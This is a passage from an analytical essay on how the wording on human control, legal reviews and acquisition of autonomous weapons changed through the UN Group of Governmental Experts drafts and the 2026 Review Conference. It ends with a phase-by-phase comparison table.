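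But the July draft had dropped a restriction on targets that the ICRC wanted restored. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, become lawful targets through their use and can stop being so before a weapon strikes them. Under this restriction, the coastal missile's target description could include landing craft but not converted fishing boats, at least if only their use made them military. A reviewer could check that before purchase. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, which the July draft lacked.

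### The order of "control" and "judgment"

The Group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript, covers an afternoon when delegations debated the paragraphs on human control. In den Bosch had suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment".

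In the old phrase "human" describes both nouns, while in the new one it clearly describes only judgment, so "control" could include the technical limits on a weapon and the procedures of the organisation that uses it. Delegations understood the difference, and several welcomed the change for that reason.

Israel supported the change. It had objected to the old phrase because readers might take it to require ongoing human control while the weapon operates. It argued that people could exercise judgment through the design of the system, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain also preferred the new order. It described human mechanisms as "only one facet" of the controls that compliance may require, and warned against concentrating on one point in a weapon's life.

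Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original wording but were willing to accept the new one. Greece was satisfied because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Panama insisted that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion, and wanted to incorporate an Irish amendment. Canada would accept the new wording only if the paragraph kept its second part, on the human role in deciding how much control an attack needs. It thought people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Britain recalled that Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human.

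In 2016, supporters of human control at acquisition wanted it in addition to control in use. By 2026, some governments were using the life-cycle idea to resist a requirement for control during operation. Their argument is partly persuasive, because a weapon can act too fast for people to supervise, and good design may then be the only control available. The argument is weaker for the coastal missile, whose six-hour flight would leave plenty of time for a person to intervene if the navy had bought a data link.

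The proposed edits included a phrase, apparently from Ireland, under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system was operating. This would probably have excluded the missile, since its crew can no longer do this after launch. Singapore objected that the phrase implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. A rule could deal with this by distinguishing between defensive guns and long searches, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's model does.

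Bangladesh worried about the opposite risk, that allowing "indirect" control might make human involvement remote or merely procedural. It also complained that terms such as "can limit" and "inter alia" turned essential safeguards into options.

The ICRC read "can" differently, as requiring that users be able to do what the draft described, even if they did not do it every time. It agreed with several states that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. But in its view, existing rules do require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It therefore considered the measures in the draft a minimum, all of them necessary, although the details would vary.

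The ICRC's reading would affect procurement, though nobody said so that afternoon. A commander can limit a missile's flight or shut it down only if the missile has those functions, and the ministry decides that when it sets the requirement and signs the contract. A duty to be able to control effects would therefore affect acquisition even if the text mentioned only use. But Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. On its view, a ministry could argue that a short flight made a link unnecessary.

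### The report of 4 September 2026

According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, in den Bosch suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegations could finish the report that evening. They adopted it by consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that he presented it to a preparatory committee the following week. The Group had used 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

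The adopted phrase is "control and human judgment", which In den Bosch described as a requirement meant to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States and Britain had proposed similar language for a neighbouring paragraph, while Panama and Bangladesh had wanted a broader reference to international law. The narrower wording keeps the text focused on war, although the case for a legal duty of human control is stronger in policing. In den Bosch also described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

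Hours before the adoption, Turkey listed paragraphs that used "must", including paragraph 37 on legal reviews. If that list was accurate, the wording on reviews became stronger after December. Turkey, which had not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the "must" paragraphs only as a reflection of each state's existing obligations. Parties to the Protocol already had a duty to conduct reviews. The stronger verb therefore creates no new obligation for parties or non-parties, although it removes the suggestion that reviews are optional.

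Paragraph 34, which was also on Turkey's list, is probably the rule against acquiring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The July draft's prohibitions were in paragraphs 31 to 34, and the December draft has four prohibitions in the same position, with the one on acquisition last. A consensus report does not make this rule a treaty obligation, even if it uses the word "must". For states that have joined the Protocol, the binding duty at acquisition is still the legal review.

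Turkey added that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The United States had made a similar argument in May 2025, when it rejected the earlier phrase as new and not required by law. Russia argued similarly at the preparatory committee, where it called human control an important element in ensuring compliance but wanted states to decide on its forms and methods. Panama had defended human control as a way to clarify existing rules and establish who is responsible for violations. Governments with these different views could agree on the adopted text because it ties control to compliance without specifying how much control compliance requires.

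The new description of the weapons could matter more for procurement than the paragraph on control. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination is capable of identifying, selecting and lethally attacking a target without its operator intervening. In den Bosch stated for the record that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function determines whether it is covered. An official can test a capability before anybody has planned a mission. The Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends partly on how the armed forces intend to use them.

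He also clarified that a particular enemy formation picked out by military personnel counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of targets does not if the system selects which members to attack. The coastal missile attacks the first vessel that matches a description, so it would fall within paragraph 25.

Aurel Sari questions the breadth of this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Earlier drafts had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. That would seem to exclude a weather station that helps a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Components that merely "operate together" might include sensors and analytical software that sometimes feed information to a weapon, in combinations that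 change with the circumstances. In den Bosch maintained that the two expressions meant the same thing.

If Sari is right, ministries might have to review equipment that is not a weapon in itself. This could close the gap left when a ministry buys targeting software in one programme and drones in another. It could also leave reviewers with no clear limit on what to review, since much military equipment can contribute to an attack.

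Governments that wanted more were disappointed, though few dismissed the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, but still called the result a solid basis. Human Rights Watch similarly judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the Group's progress but was sufficient to start negotiations. The Group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudging" their legal nature, and decide by consensus how to continue.

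### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol to the CCW. According to JURIST, most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs the technology. It also cited its 2024 working paper, which called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Neither position rules out careful procurement, and the Pentagon already has detailed rules. The disagreement was about whether other governments should be able to hold a state to such rules.

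The Stop Killer Robots campaign's figures show growing support for a treaty, but they measure different things. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 that accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations. During the Review Conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting *or open to negotiating* a binding instrument, a weaker commitment than the headline suggests.

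The conference gave the Group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The Group is to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and governments will decide only after the drafting. Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" because consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on such a mandate and again called for binding rules that would preserve "meaningful human control".

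A ministry that orders the coastal missile in 2027 will therefore probably sign the contract before it knows whether the instrument will bind anyone. It can already take the wording into account, but no international body will require it to.

### The wording phase by phase

In the table, "December" means the draft of 18 December 2025, and "September" means the report adopted in 2026. The last column refers to international law.

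| Phase | 2018 and 2019 wording | 2025 and 2026 wording | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | "Political direction" (2018) | December: judgement and control "across the lifecycle", with no separate stage | No |
| Design and development | Risk assessments "should be part" of the cycle (2019) | December: the measures "must be taken into account" | No |
| Legal review | States must determine whether a weapon is lawful, "in accordance with" their obligations (2019) | December: "should"; September: "must", by Turkey's account | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
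| Testing | "Testing, evaluation and certification" (2018) | December: states "should" test; September: people can understand the expected effects | No separate duty |
| Acquisition | Security and proliferation risks "should be considered" (2019) | December: states "shall refrain" from acquiring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | No, although using such weapons is already unlawful |
| Use | Human-machine interaction "should ensure" compliance (2019) | December: "human judgement and control"; September: "control and human judgment" | The existing rules on attacks bind; the phrases do not |
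| Afterwards | "Post-use assessment" (2018) | December: states "must ensure" that they can investigate incidents | Only as far as existing law requires investigation |
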